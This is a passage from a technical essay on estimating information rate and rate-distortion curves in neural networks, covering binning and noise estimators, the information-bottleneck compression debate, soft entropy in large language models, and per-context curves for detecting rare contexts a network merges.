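On a finite data set, the rate is finite but usually stays constant during training. With N distinct and equally likely inputs, it reaches its maximum of ln N whenever each input produces different activations. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that this happens for practically all weights if the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is. With 4,096 inputs, the rate is then 8.3 nats (12 bits) both before and after training. Even a narrow layer can have this rate, because arbitrarily small differences between activations are enough to distinguish the inputs.

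In the Sunday shops example, suppose one unit in the summary has the value 0.500 for ordinary towns and 0.501 for resorts, which make up 1% of towns. The unit carries 0.056 nats about the type of town, the same as if the values were 0 and 1. A later layer could multiply the difference by a thousand and use it. If none does, the network will treat resorts as ordinary towns, even though the exact rate still includes those 0.056 nats. A useful measure of rate therefore has to specify the smallest difference that counts.

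### Ways to obtain a finite rate

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binning | Information left after rounding the activations | Depends on the bin width |
| Added noise | Information that survives noise of a chosen strength | Depends on the noise level and the scale of the layer |
| Variational bottleneck | An upper limit on the rate of a noisy encoder | Can be far too high |
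| Quantised activations | The exact rate of a low-precision network on a data set | Reaches its maximum in wide networks |
| Bottleneck width | The most information the layer could carry | Usually far above the actual rate |

Binning divides each unit's range into m equal intervals and records only which interval contains the activation. The rate of this rounded code is its entropy, which the analyst finds by counting how often each combination of bins occurs. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the values 0.500 and 0.501 share a bin, so the measured rate omits the distinction between resorts and ordinary towns, but with 2,000 bins the rate includes it.

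Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, measured the same networks with 30, 100 and 256 bins and got very different results. One network used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With 30 bins, its later layers sometimes appeared to contain more information about the target than earlier ones, which is impossible. In wide layers, the measured rate can stay near its maximum even with very few bins. Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per unit on a network for recognising handwritten digits, and every layer still had a rate close to 9.21 nats, the maximum for 10,000 images.

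Rounding can only remove information, so if an analyst plots a binned rate against the distortion of the unrounded network, the point may fall below the optimal curve, where no code can be. To avoid this, the analyst has to measure the distortion of predictions made from the rounded code.

Another method adds random noise to the activations and calculates how much information survives. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) explains that binning and noise give similar kinds of result. Both depend on how far apart the network places its inputs, relative to the bin width or noise strength.

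Because of this dependence on distance, networks that behave identically can have different rates. If a unit's activation has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and noise with variance 1 is added, the rate is ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. Multiplying the activation by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged but, with the same noise, raises the rate to ½ ln 101, or 2.31 nats. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes a family of linear networks whose rates differ in this way.

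Goldfeld and colleagues made the noise part of the network during both training and use, so the rate describes how the network works. Their digit network misclassified an average of 50 validation images without noise, 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and 2,200 at 0.5. An analyst could choose the strongest noise that leaves accuracy almost unchanged. But average accuracy hardly depends on rare contexts, so even this noise might erase the record of the resorts.

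A variational bottleneck also uses a noisy encoder, and trains the network with a penalty on an upper bound on its rate. Alemi and colleagues introduced this method for deep networks in 2017. The exact rate is the average divergence between the distribution of codes for one input and the distribution of codes overall:

I(X;X̂) = E[ KL( p(x̂|x) ‖ p(x̂) ) ]

The overall distribution p(x̂) is hard to calculate, so the method replaces it with a simple distribution r(x̂), often a standard Gaussian. This gives

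E[ KL( p(x̂|x) ‖ r(x̂) ) ] = I(X;X̂) + KL( p(x̂) ‖ r(x̂) )

The last term is never negative, so the result is an upper bound on the rate, but it can be far above the rate. Suppose the delivery robot's encoder gives corridor rooms a code near −2 and stair rooms a code near +2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two kinds of room are equally common, the rate is 0.69 nats, because their codes almost never overlap. With a standard Gaussian for r, the bound is 2.32 nats.

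This overestimate makes a network look less efficient than it is, but cannot put it below the optimal curve. Changing the weight on the penalty produces networks at different rates, which makes the method convenient for tracing a curve. The method cannot measure the rate of an existing deterministic network, because an analyst who adds a noisy encoder to such a network measures the rate of the new encoder.

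Quantising the activations makes the representation discrete. Throughout training, Lorenzen and colleagues rounded every activation to one of 256 values before passing it to the next layer. Binning rounds only the analyst's copy of the activations, whereas here the network computes with the rounded values. The network's rate on a data set can therefore be calculated exactly by counting.

A layer's width also limits its rate. A layer of d units that can each take m values has at most m^d codes, so its rate cannot exceed d ln m nats. Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, estimates that a 32-bit number has about 2³¹ usable values between −1 and 1. A layer of 128 such units could therefore have 2³⁹⁶⁸ codes and carry up to 3,968 bits, far more than it needs to give every image in any real data set a separate code. Pereg also warns against assuming that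 a representation must be compressed. Some networks that turn one image or signal into another have representations much wider than their inputs.

### How much information a sample can establish

A finite rate can still be hard to estimate. Goldfeld and colleagues proved that their estimator for noisy networks converges, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of units. For a small network whose widest hidden layer had ten units, they would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error of at most about 0.8 nats, which is about 14 times the rate needed to record which towns are resorts. They used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result.

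McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose a method takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information, and that the bound is correct with 99% probability whatever the distribution. On any distribution, with at least 96% probability, the bound it returns will be no higher than

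2 ln N + 5 nats

With 10,000 samples, the highest rate that can be established is 23.4 nats, and with a million it is 32.6. Establishing a rate of 100 nats would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

The proof relies on the fact that small samples rarely contain repeats. Suppose an analyst draws 10,000 codes and sees no repeats. The network might have a trillion trillion codes or only a few billion, since 10,000 draws from a few billion would probably also contain no repeats. A method that must be valid in both cases cannot give a value higher than the entropy of the smaller set.

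The limit doesn't apply to upper bounds, or to estimates without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating H(X̂) and H(X̂|X) separately, each by the log loss of a fitted probability model, and subtracting the second from the first. Each log loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but the difference can be too high or too low. A guaranteed estimate may also be feasible if the analyst knows more about the distribution, for instance that the network has few possible codes.

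### The dispute over a compression phase

These problems of measurement led to a long argument about whether networks compress their inputs as they learn. Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested in 2015 describing each layer of a network by two numbers, its information about the input and its information about the target. A graph of one against the other is called the information plane.

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) followed small networks across this plane during training. The task was to sort all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. The largest networks had seven layers, which narrowed from 12 tanh units to 2. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used 30 bins and averaged over 50 random starting points.

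Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the target, followed by a much longer compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. They attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which updates the weights using a few examples at a time. They believed compression was largely responsible for the ability of deep networks to generalise. They also reported that the trained layers lay on or very close to the optimal information-bottleneck curve.

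Saxe and colleagues disputed the claims that compression is general, that it comes from the randomness of training, and that it causes generalisation. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression disappeared from the hidden layers. They explained the difference with a single tanh unit. As its weight grows during training, more of its outputs approach −1 or 1, until nearly all of them fall in the two outermost bins and the measured information drops towards 1 bit. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading over more bins.

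The compression also appeared when Saxe and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, which removes the randomness from the updates. Some of their networks compressed but generalised poorly, while others generalised well without compressing.

In the public reviews of the first version of this work, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly" and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe and colleagues tried two other estimators and still found no compression in their own ReLU networks.

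Goldfeld and colleagues found that in their noisy networks, where the rate is finite, it sometimes fell during training. It fell when the representations of inputs from the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to distinguish. The same clustering happened in deterministic networks, and the binned measurements in the original graphs had been tracking it. But clustering did not explain generalisation either. Constraining the weights to prevent tight clusters also removed the compression, yet test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint.

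By 2020 the published results were mixed. Of the 20 sets of experiments in Geiger's review, six showed compression, five did not, and nine had inconsistent results. Geiger judged the evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation stronger than the evidence for one.

Lorenzen and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with quantised activations, which removed the estimation error. The tanh network compressed in its output layer and last hidden layer, while the ReLU network compressed only in its output layer. On handwritten digits, a ReLU network with a layer of only two units compressed slightly in its hidden layers, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and in almost every layer their rate stayed at its maximum throughout training.

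So only some networks compress, and a network can generalise without compressing. Later work has mostly added cases. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several ReLU networks that compressed, one of them only when training penalised large weights. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a finding by Gabrié and colleagues that ReLU networks can compress if the input contains information irrelevant to the task. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) examines networks whose activations take only two values and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation.

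Descriptions of the original result still differ. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) states that the compression in tanh networks was not a genuine information-theoretic effect, while Lorenzen and colleagues write that it was not an artefact of binning. The two statements are about different networks. A deterministic network with continuous activations cannot lose information in this way, but its low-precision counterpart can.

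Another experiment by Saxe and colleagues may be the most useful result for detecting over-generalisation. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were noise. Information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell, but the total rate showed no compression phase, because information about the other 30 kept increasing. A network can therefore lose particular information without its total rate falling. The loss was harmless here, but information about a rare context could be lost in the same way.

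### Soft entropy and large language models

Counting bins becomes impractical in a large language model. The largest model that Conklin and colleagues studied has 64 layers and represents each token by 5,120 numbers in every layer. Binning each number separately would multiply the memory needed by the number of bins. They used a cheaper method called soft entropy, which Conklin had introduced in a thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It works as follows:

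1. Run text through the model and take the vector of activations for each token in each layer. Scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose 100 reference directions at random. The same ones serve for all the tokens in a layer.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the token's vector and each reference direction wᵢ. Convert the similarities into 100 probabilities with a softmax, which gives the closest directions most of the weight:

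   qᵢ = exp( cos(x̂,wᵢ)/τ ) / Σⱼ exp( cos(x̂,wⱼ)/τ )

4. Average these probabilities over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result. Divide it by ln 100, the largest possible value, and average over the layers. The result, H(X̂), lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat the calculation for each group of tokens that share a label x, such as all occurrences of the word "shop". The information about the label is H(X̂) − Σ p(x) H(X̂|x).

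The temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax favours the closest directions. Random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so their cosines are tiny. Conklin and colleagues therefore lower τ as the dimension d grows, approximately according to

τ = 1/√(2d ln 100)

With 5,120 dimensions, τ is 0.0046. A typical cosine between random vectors is about 0.014, and dividing by τ turns it into a score of about 3.

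The procedure chooses one of the 100 directions at random for each token, with probabilities qᵢ, and measures how much information the choice gives about the label. Soft entropy therefore adds noise, and it can measure at most 4.6 nats per layer because there are only 100 directions. This low limit avoids having to estimate very large quantities from few samples, but the result can be far below the model's actual rate. Conklin and colleagues accept this and use the values only for comparisons on the same text.

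They took 10,000 samples of up to 512 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. They measured the information about the current token, which they call complexity and which stands in for the rate, and the information about the next token, which they call expressivity. In other versions, they used groups of two, three or four tokens as labels instead of single tokens, counting backwards for the input and forwards for the target.

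To follow training, they used OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). In the 7-billion-parameter model, both kinds of information rose at first. Then, as the training loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next one stayed steady. With longer labels, both fell in the later phase. The 32-billion-parameter model also showed the two-phase pattern. The pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model did not change when they used 50 reference directions instead of 100, or when they used different text.

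The 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model completed the first phase but failed to compress afterwards. Its ratio of target information to input information fluctuated and slowly declined, meaning that it kept more input information for each nat of target information. If anything, this suggests that the model was keeping unnecessary detail, not merging too many contexts. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity. The amount of training seems to matter too. In the older Pythia family, a 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed after training on only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was still gaining information when its training ended.

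Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished open models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated:

| Measure of the model | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
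| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 |
| Information about which answers people prefer | 0.76 |

The ratio is a moderate predictor of performance, even though it was calculated using only general web text. It did not predict scores on the instruction-following benchmark, where the correlation was 0.07. Models in the same family share much of their design and training, so the 47 models provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The information about preferred answers, calculated from a separate set of 10,000 samples labelled with the answers people had chosen or rejected, was a better predictor. Performance therefore seems to depend more on which information a model keeps than on how efficiently it keeps it.

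### Judging the ratio as a test for over-generalisation

Conklin and colleagues call their ratio "optimality" and treat a value of 1 as the limit of efficient compression, though they acknowledge that this limit is generally looser than the true information-bottleneck curve. For the Sunday shops at ε = 1%, no code can have a ratio above 0.37, because even the best soft code keeps no information once the penalty on rate exceeds that value. A summary that records every resort perfectly has a ratio of only 0.31. A low ratio can therefore mean that the target is hard to predict rather than that the representation is wasteful.

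Shortening the input to a few tokens can also make the ratio exceed 1 without any error in the measurement. A representation cannot hold more information about the target than about the whole input, but it can hold more about the next token than about the current one. For example, a layer could discard the current token and keep information from earlier sentences about what comes next.

Sparse data can also push the ratio towards 1. If every group of four tokens before a given point occurs only once in the sample, and so does every group after it, then each input or target label corresponds to a single vector. The two kinds of information are then equal, so the ratio is 1 for any model. Conklin and colleagues found higher ratios with longer labels and attributed them to the pressure on models to represent tokens in context, but sparse data may account for some of the increase. They warn that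 sparse data makes their four-token estimates noisy.

Four tokens would rarely identify a context anyway. If a text describes a resort and a question about its shops comes 200 words later, the labels near the question are the same as they would be for an ordinary town, so the estimate would not directly show whether the model still represents the resort. Scaling all the vectors to length 1 may remove further evidence, since some research that Conklin and colleagues cite suggests that vector length mostly encodes word frequency.

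Each finished model also provides only one point on the graph. The 47 models differ in size, data and training, so the slope of a line through their points would not show how much distortion changes with rate as a single model is compressed.

Averaging is the most serious limitation for rare contexts, because the standard calculation weights each token by its frequency. Conklin and colleagues repeated the calculation for the OLMo2 models with equal weight for every distinct token, and found the same two phases. Equal weighting gives rare tokens more influence, but not necessarily rare contexts, which can consist entirely of common words.

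The ratio can even improve when a model merges a rare context. Suppose a model keeps 0.70 nats of information about its input and 0.56 nats about its target, a ratio of 0.80. Fully recording which towns are resorts accounts for 0.056 nats of the first amount and 0.017 of the second. If the model merges resorts with ordinary towns and nothing else changes, the amounts fall to 0.644 and 0.543 nats. The ratio rises to 0.84, while accuracy on resorts falls from 90% to 10%. The ratio rises whenever a model drops a distinction whose own ratio is below the model's overall ratio.

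## Tracing a curve for each context

An overall score can improve while a model loses a rare context, so an analyst needs a separate curve for each context. A per-context curve plots the distortion within one context against the rate of the whole representation. All the curves share one rate because every input passes through the same representation. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the contexts that might call for different answers, and fix the distortion measure. The predicted thresholds help to decide which contexts to include.
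2. Set aside test cases from each context. Leave the training data in its natural proportions, because extra rare cases would change the price at which the best code merges them.
3. Train or compress the network at a series of compression prices, from almost zero up to the price at which the rate reaches zero. Doubling the price each time covers a wide range with few runs.
4. At each price, measure the rate over all contexts in their natural proportions, and the distortion in each context separately.
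5. Plot the curves and look for the rate below which each context's distortion starts to rise. Then add more prices around each of these bends.

For the Sunday shops, with resorts making up 1% of towns, we can calculate the best soft code at each price. Rates and losses are in nats:

| Compression price | Overall rate | Extra loss in ordinary towns | Extra loss in resorts | Average extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
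| Almost 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.049 | 0.00002 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| 0.31 | 0.031 | 0.0001 | 0.64 | 0.0065 |
| 0.35 | 0.011 | 0.0002 | 1.29 | 0.013 |
| 0.37 or more | 0 | 0.0003 | 1.69 | 0.017 |

The resort curve bends at 0.056 nats, the rate needed to record every resort. As the rate falls below that, the loss in resorts climbs to 1.69 nats, while the curve for ordinary towns stays almost flat. In a real network the bend would occur at a much higher overall rate, because the representation also records many other things.

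A per-context curve can rise as the rate increases, even though the overall optimal curve never does. Suppose ordinary towns and resorts are equally common, and in a few market towns half the shops open on Sundays. At a rate of zero, the model predicts 50% everywhere, which is right for the market towns. Once the code separates resorts from ordinary towns, the market towns must share a code with one of them, and their extra loss rises to about 0.5 nats. This loss falls again only when the market towns get their own code.

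### Computing the true curve for a small problem

If the inputs and codes are few enough to list in a table, an analyst can calculate the optimal curve with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published independently in 1972. It needs the share p(x) of each input, the distortion d(x,x̂) for each pair of input and code, and a price γ. It starts with every code equally common and then repeats two updates:

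p(x̂|x) = p(x̂) exp(−d(x,x̂)/γ) / Z(x)

p(x̂) = Σ p(x) p(x̂|x)

The first update computes an encoder by applying the earlier equation for optimal encoders to the current code frequencies. The second recalculates the code frequencies from that encoder. The analyst repeats both updates until the rate stops changing, records the rate and distortion as one point on the curve, and moves to the next trade-off weight.

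In the example of buildings with light switches, 1% have reversed wiring. The distortion is 1 when the summary records the wrong wiring and 0 otherwise, and each nat of information in the summary counts as much as 0.189 errors. After the first pass, the encoder records 99.5% of the reversed buildings correctly. This falls to 75% and then 60% over the next two passes, and settles at about 50%. The exact solution in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* confirms the result. At an average error of 0.5%, the best code gets 49.7% of the reversed buildings wrong, but only about one in 39,000 of the ordinary ones.

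The information bottleneck needs a third update, for the predictions made from each code:

p(y|x̂) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|x̂)

The algorithm then recalculates the divergences between these predictions and the correct ones. Because this version can stop at a local optimum, the starting point matters. *Critical Slowing Down Near Topological Transitions in Rate-Distortion Problems* (Agmon, Benger and colleagues, 2021) describes reverse annealing, which begins with a low weight on rate and uses each solution as the starting point for the next, higher weight. In the paper's ordinary rate-distortion example, this always converged faster than starting from equal frequencies.

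In the bottleneck, the direction of the sweep can also move the bend. With resorts at 1%, a sweep that gradually raises the penalty on rate can keep part of the distinction until the penalty reaches 0.37. A sweep that starts from the merged code and lowers the penalty may not separate the resorts until 0.066, where small changes to that code start to help.

The algorithm is slowest near the bends. Close to a solution, each iteration multiplies the remaining error by a roughly constant factor. If the factor is 0.9, reducing the error a billionfold takes about 200 iterations, and if it is 0.99, about 2,000. Agmon and colleagues prove that the factor approaches 1 near values of the rate-distortion trade-off parameter at which the number of codes in use changes. In their example with four inputs, the number of iterations rose about tenfold near each of three such values. An analyst who stops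 once the rate barely changes may stop too early and blur the bend. Agmon and colleagues leave open whether ordinary network training slows down in the same way.

Per-context curves depend on which inputs the encoder merges, so the overall rate and average distortion are not enough to determine them. At a critical trade-off weight, several encoders can have the same rate and average distortion but concentrate the distortion in different contexts. *Computability of the Optimizer for Rate Distortion Functions* (2025) proves that no single algorithm can compute the best encoder for every rate-distortion problem. For a small problem, running the optimisation from several starting points is a sensible check.

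### Retraining a network or compressing it afterwards

An image or a page of text has far too many possible values for such a table. One alternative is to train a new network for each value of the compression weight γ. Researchers often do this with a β-VAE (variational autoencoder), a variational bottleneck whose decoder reconstructs the input. Its β multiplies the rate, so β equals γ, not 1/γ.

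Retraining for each rate-distortion trade-off multiplies the computing time by the number of trade-offs. *Multi-Rate VAE* (Bae, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 38,492 seconds, or nearly 11 hours, for eight training runs of one image model. The paper's method learned the whole curve in a single run of 5,040 seconds. It picks a random trade-off at each training step and scales the signals in every layer by an amount that depends on that trade-off. Its overall curves were as good as those from separate runs, and sometimes better. But sharing one set of weights across all trade-offs could affect a rare context without visibly changing the overall curve, so it would be worth training a few separate networks as a check.

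The other approach is to train one network normally and then compress its representation, for instance by adding noise, rounding the activations more coarsely or fitting a small encoder to them. At each level of compression, the analyst should fit a new decoder on separate data. Otherwise the distortion includes errors that arise only because the later layers were never trained on the compressed representation.

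*Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives a method for estimating the rate-distortion curve of a model that generates data from random codes. The method moves in small steps from the model's general distribution of codes to codes that reproduce a given input closely. Each step gives one point on the estimated curve, which is an upper bound on the whole true curve. Estimating the curve takes about as much computation as a single estimate of the probability the model assigns to the data.

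Retraining under compression shows which contexts a network of this design tends to lose, while compressing a network after training shows which distinctions it already holds and how easily they disappear. If a network has merged resorts with ordinary towns, its resort curve will be high at every rate and have no bend, because there is no distinction left for compression to remove. New networks trained under light compression might still separate the two.

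The two approaches can also put the bend in different places when the network has kept the distinction. If the network encodes it as a difference as small as 0.500 against 0.501, a little noise added after training will erase it, however useful it is for prediction. A network trained with that noise could learn to move the two values further apart. A bend that appears only in the curve made after training therefore indicates that this network's code is fragile, not that networks of this kind can't keep the distinction at that rate.

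### Straight segments that a sweep jumps over

Sweeping the weight on rate can miss most of the curve when the input fully determines the target. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the loss then falls by exactly one nat per nat of rate until the code identifies the target, and is flat after that. The curve is therefore two straight segments that meet at a corner. The best code lies at the corner for every weight between 0 and 1. A theorem in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) states that all points on the sloping segment are equally good at a weight of exactly 1, so no weight picks out a particular point between the segment's ends.

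This situation is common because most classification data sets contain each image only once, with one label, so the image always determines the label in the training data. If the labels are slightly noisy, the best codes still lie close to the corner.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy layer of two units. As they varied the weight on compression, they found only three kinds of solution. At zero weight, the layer kept about 8 nats of information. At low positive weights it kept 2.3 nats, enough to separate the ten digits into tight clusters. At higher weights it kept nothing. The drop to zero came at a weight of about 0.45 instead of the theoretical 1, which they attribute to practical details of the optimisation. A measured curve can therefore jump at a different weight from the one theory predicts.

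The sign of a straight segment is a gap in the measured rates that additional prices do not fill. Kolchinsky and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the square of the rate:

distortion + γ × rate²

Along the sloping segment, the minimum lies where 2γ × rate = 1, so each value of γ selects a different rate. With this penalty, the network formed ten clusters at γ = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. The formula predicts that it should still separate all ten digits at 0.2, so training again compressed more than expected.

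Even with the gap filled, the curve did not determine which digits the network merged. In one run at γ = 0.5, digits 1 and 7 had clusters of their own and the other eight shared one. Other runs at the same γ grouped the digits differently. Since the digits are about equally common, any division into groups of eight, one and one has nearly the same rate and average loss. A digit in the group of eight has an extra loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and a digit with its own cluster has none. If the grouping were random, averaging over many runs would give every digit an extra loss of 1.66 nats, a value that no digit has in any single run. An analyst should therefore plot every run separately as well as the average.

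### Bends that come from training

Two networks trained with the same rate penalty can differ because of their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. This noise affects a bend in the curve more than a single point, because measuring a change of slope takes at least three points. For evenly spaced rates, we can measure the bend by D₁ − 2D₂ + D₃. If each distortion varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, this quantity has a standard deviation of √6 × 0.02, or 0.049 nats, so an apparent bend of 0.05 nats could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs at each penalty would reduce the standard deviation to 0.022 nats.

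A genuine bend should reappear near the same rate in new runs. Kolchinsky and colleagues made 20 runs at each setting of the trade-off between rate and distortion, and kept the one with the best value of the objective. This helps show how good a network can be, but measuring how often training loses a context requires all 20 runs. The best run overall may also do poorly on a rare context, because that context has little weight in the objective.

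Too little training data can also change a curve's shape. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, analysed a VAE with a linear encoder and decoder. When the weight on the rate term exceeded a threshold, the rate was zero however much data the VAE had, but reaching the optimal curve at high rates and low distortion required a relatively large data set. They found similar behaviour in nonlinear VAEs on real data. More training data may therefore lower a context's distortion if it stays high when the weight is low, but will not help if the weight is high enough to make the rate collapse. A rare context is probably the first to have too few examples, although their analysis did not separate contexts.

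### Collecting enough cases from a rare context

Suppose a network's accuracy in some context is about 90%, and we want to estimate it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives

n = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96/0.03)² ≈ 384

If a context makes up 0.1% of cases, it takes about 384,000 random draws to find 384 cases from it. Sampling each context separately avoids this, and 384 cases from each of 20 contexts come to 7,680 in total.

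The analyst then has to weight each context's distortion by its natural share p_k to get the overall average, and correct the rate in the same way. A summary that records every resort has a rate of 0.056 nats when resorts make up 1% of towns, but its rate would appear to be 0.69 nats in a test set with equal numbers of resorts and other towns. The variational bound on the rate is an average over inputs, so the analyst can calculate it within each context and combine the results with the weights p_k. If the analyst estimates the rate by counting codes instead, they have to weight each case by p_k/n_k, where n_k is the number of test cases from its context.

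Locating a bend in the curve means comparing networks at neighbouring compression settings, which can take more cases. With separate samples, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% requires nearly 700 cases at each setting. Testing both networks on the same cases usually requires far fewer. If accuracy falls by five percentage points on 200 shared cases because ten right answers become wrong and no wrong answers become right, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about once in 500 tests.

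If the available data contain too few cases, someone has to write or simulate more. The new cases may be easier than real ones or differ in other ways, so the results are worth comparing with whatever real cases exist.

### An experiment with limited capacity

In *The geometry of efficient codes*, D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo (2025) tested how a limit on rate changes what a β-VAE represents. They made 200,000 black-and-white images of 13 by 13 pixels, each with one vertical corridor in the upper half and another in the lower half. Each corridor could be in any of 13 positions, so there were 169 combinations. If all combinations are equally common, recording both positions exactly takes ln 169 ≈ 5.1 nats.

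They set a target for the rate and penalised any departure from it, instead of fixing a weight for the trade-off between rate and distortion. This can also reach points on a straight segment of the curve that a sweep over weights would skip. The targets were 0.3, 1, 3, 6 and 10 nats, although their methods section gives the lowest as 0.1.

With balanced data and 10 nats, the network used a separate internal channel for each corridor's position. At 0.3 nats, the images' average codes clustered around four prototypes, one for each combination of left and right. D'Amato and colleagues call this prototypization. Reliably separating four equally common groups takes 1.39 nats, so the noisy codes for these groups must still have overlapped considerably.

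In one unbalanced data set, images with the lower corridor in the left or middle positions (0 to 6) appeared ten times as often as images with it further right. At a capacity of 10 nats, the network represented both kinds. At 0.3 nats, it recorded the position of the lower corridor only for the common kind, and it reconstructed rare images with the lower corridor at position 3, the middle of the common range. D'Amato and colleagues call this specialization. The overall reconstruction error still fell with capacity much as it did for balanced data, so the overall curve did not show that the network had dropped the rare images.

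They also trained networks to reconstruct the images and classify them at the same time. One network had to judge whether the upper corridor was to the left of the lower one or aligned with it. At 0.3 nats, it kept little except the answer, and its codes formed two clusters, an effect they call orthogonalization. Another network had to sort the images into 25 classes, which takes about 3.2 nats. At low capacity, it separated only nine classes and merged the other 16 into one. A third network was trained on four tasks at once and learned only two of them at low capacity.

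A linear classifier trained afterwards on the reconstruction network's frozen code could not tell whether the corridors were aligned, even though at high capacity the code contained both positions. When the classifier was trained jointly with the network, the network developed a separate channel for alignment and the classifier succeeded. The frozen code had therefore not merged aligned and misaligned corridors, but a linear classifier could not decode the difference.

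The study shows that a capacity limit can make a network ignore rare inputs while the overall curve looks normal. It doesn't show at what capacity this begins, because the detailed comparison covers only the highest and lowest capacities. D'Amato and colleagues also trained each model only once at each capacity, so they could not measure variation between runs. The rare images made up nearly a tenth of the data, a much milder imbalance than 1% or 0.1%.

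D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) later ran a finer sweep in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*. They trained β-VAEs at 14 capacities from 50 to 5,000 nats on images of 1 to 50 black squares, estimated the number of squares from the codes, and plotted the estimates separately for each true number, which is close to a set of per-context curves. Networks with low capacity underestimated large numbers. Even at 5,000 nats, where the average error was 1.71 squares, the error grew steadily with the number of squares. The overall error fell smoothly as capacity increased, following a power law with a constant added, so the larger errors on images with many squares would have been easy to miss from that curve alone.

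## Reading the shape of the curve

Two equally accurate networks can have rate-distortion curves of different shapes. As the rate falls, distortion may rise steadily in one network but stay low and then rise sharply in the other. The second shape could be read as a sign that the network has merged too much. The most detailed attempt to read curves in this way comes from research on vision and builds on a theory of how people generalise.

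### Why generalisation falls exponentially

Sims (2018), in *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception*, derived Shepard's exponential law of generalisation from rate-distortion theory by treating perception as an encoder with a limited rate. Let p(b|a) be the probability that a person who is shown stimulus a identifies it as b. Shepard measured generalisation between the two by

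G(a,b) = √[ p(b|a) p(a|b) / ( p(a|a) p(b|b) ) ]

If perception is optimal, the equation for optimal encoders applies:

p(b|a) = p(b) exp(−L(a,b)/γ) / Z(a)

Here L(a,b) is the cost of mistaking a for b. When we substitute this into Shepard's measure, the terms p(b) and Z(a) cancel. If an error costs the same in both directions and a correct answer costs nothing, the result is

G(a,b) = exp(−L(a,b)/γ)

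Generalisation therefore falls exponentially with the loss from confusing the two stimuli. With γ = 0.5, G is 0.14 when the loss is 1 and 0.02 when it is 2. With γ = 1, the same losses give 0.37 and 0.14, so generalisation is broader.

Sims fitted this formula very closely to nine published experiments in which people identified tastes, colours, musical timbres and other stimuli. But he had estimated the costs from the same confusions that the formula had to explain, so he looked for predictions that depended less on the fit. In an experiment with spoken consonants at six noise levels, the theory predicted how quickly generalisation would fall at each level, with no free parameters. In another, people lost more points for overestimating the loudness of a tone than for underestimating it, and the costs inferred from their answers were also lopsided. Sims also tested the JPEG image format,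 whose costs he could work out from the algorithm itself, and found that its errors followed an exponential curve too.

However, an exponential curve is weak evidence of efficient coding. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that any reasonable perceptual scale has shift invariance, meaning that adding a constant to every value makes no real difference. He shows that this property is enough to produce the exponential form, without assuming anything about information.

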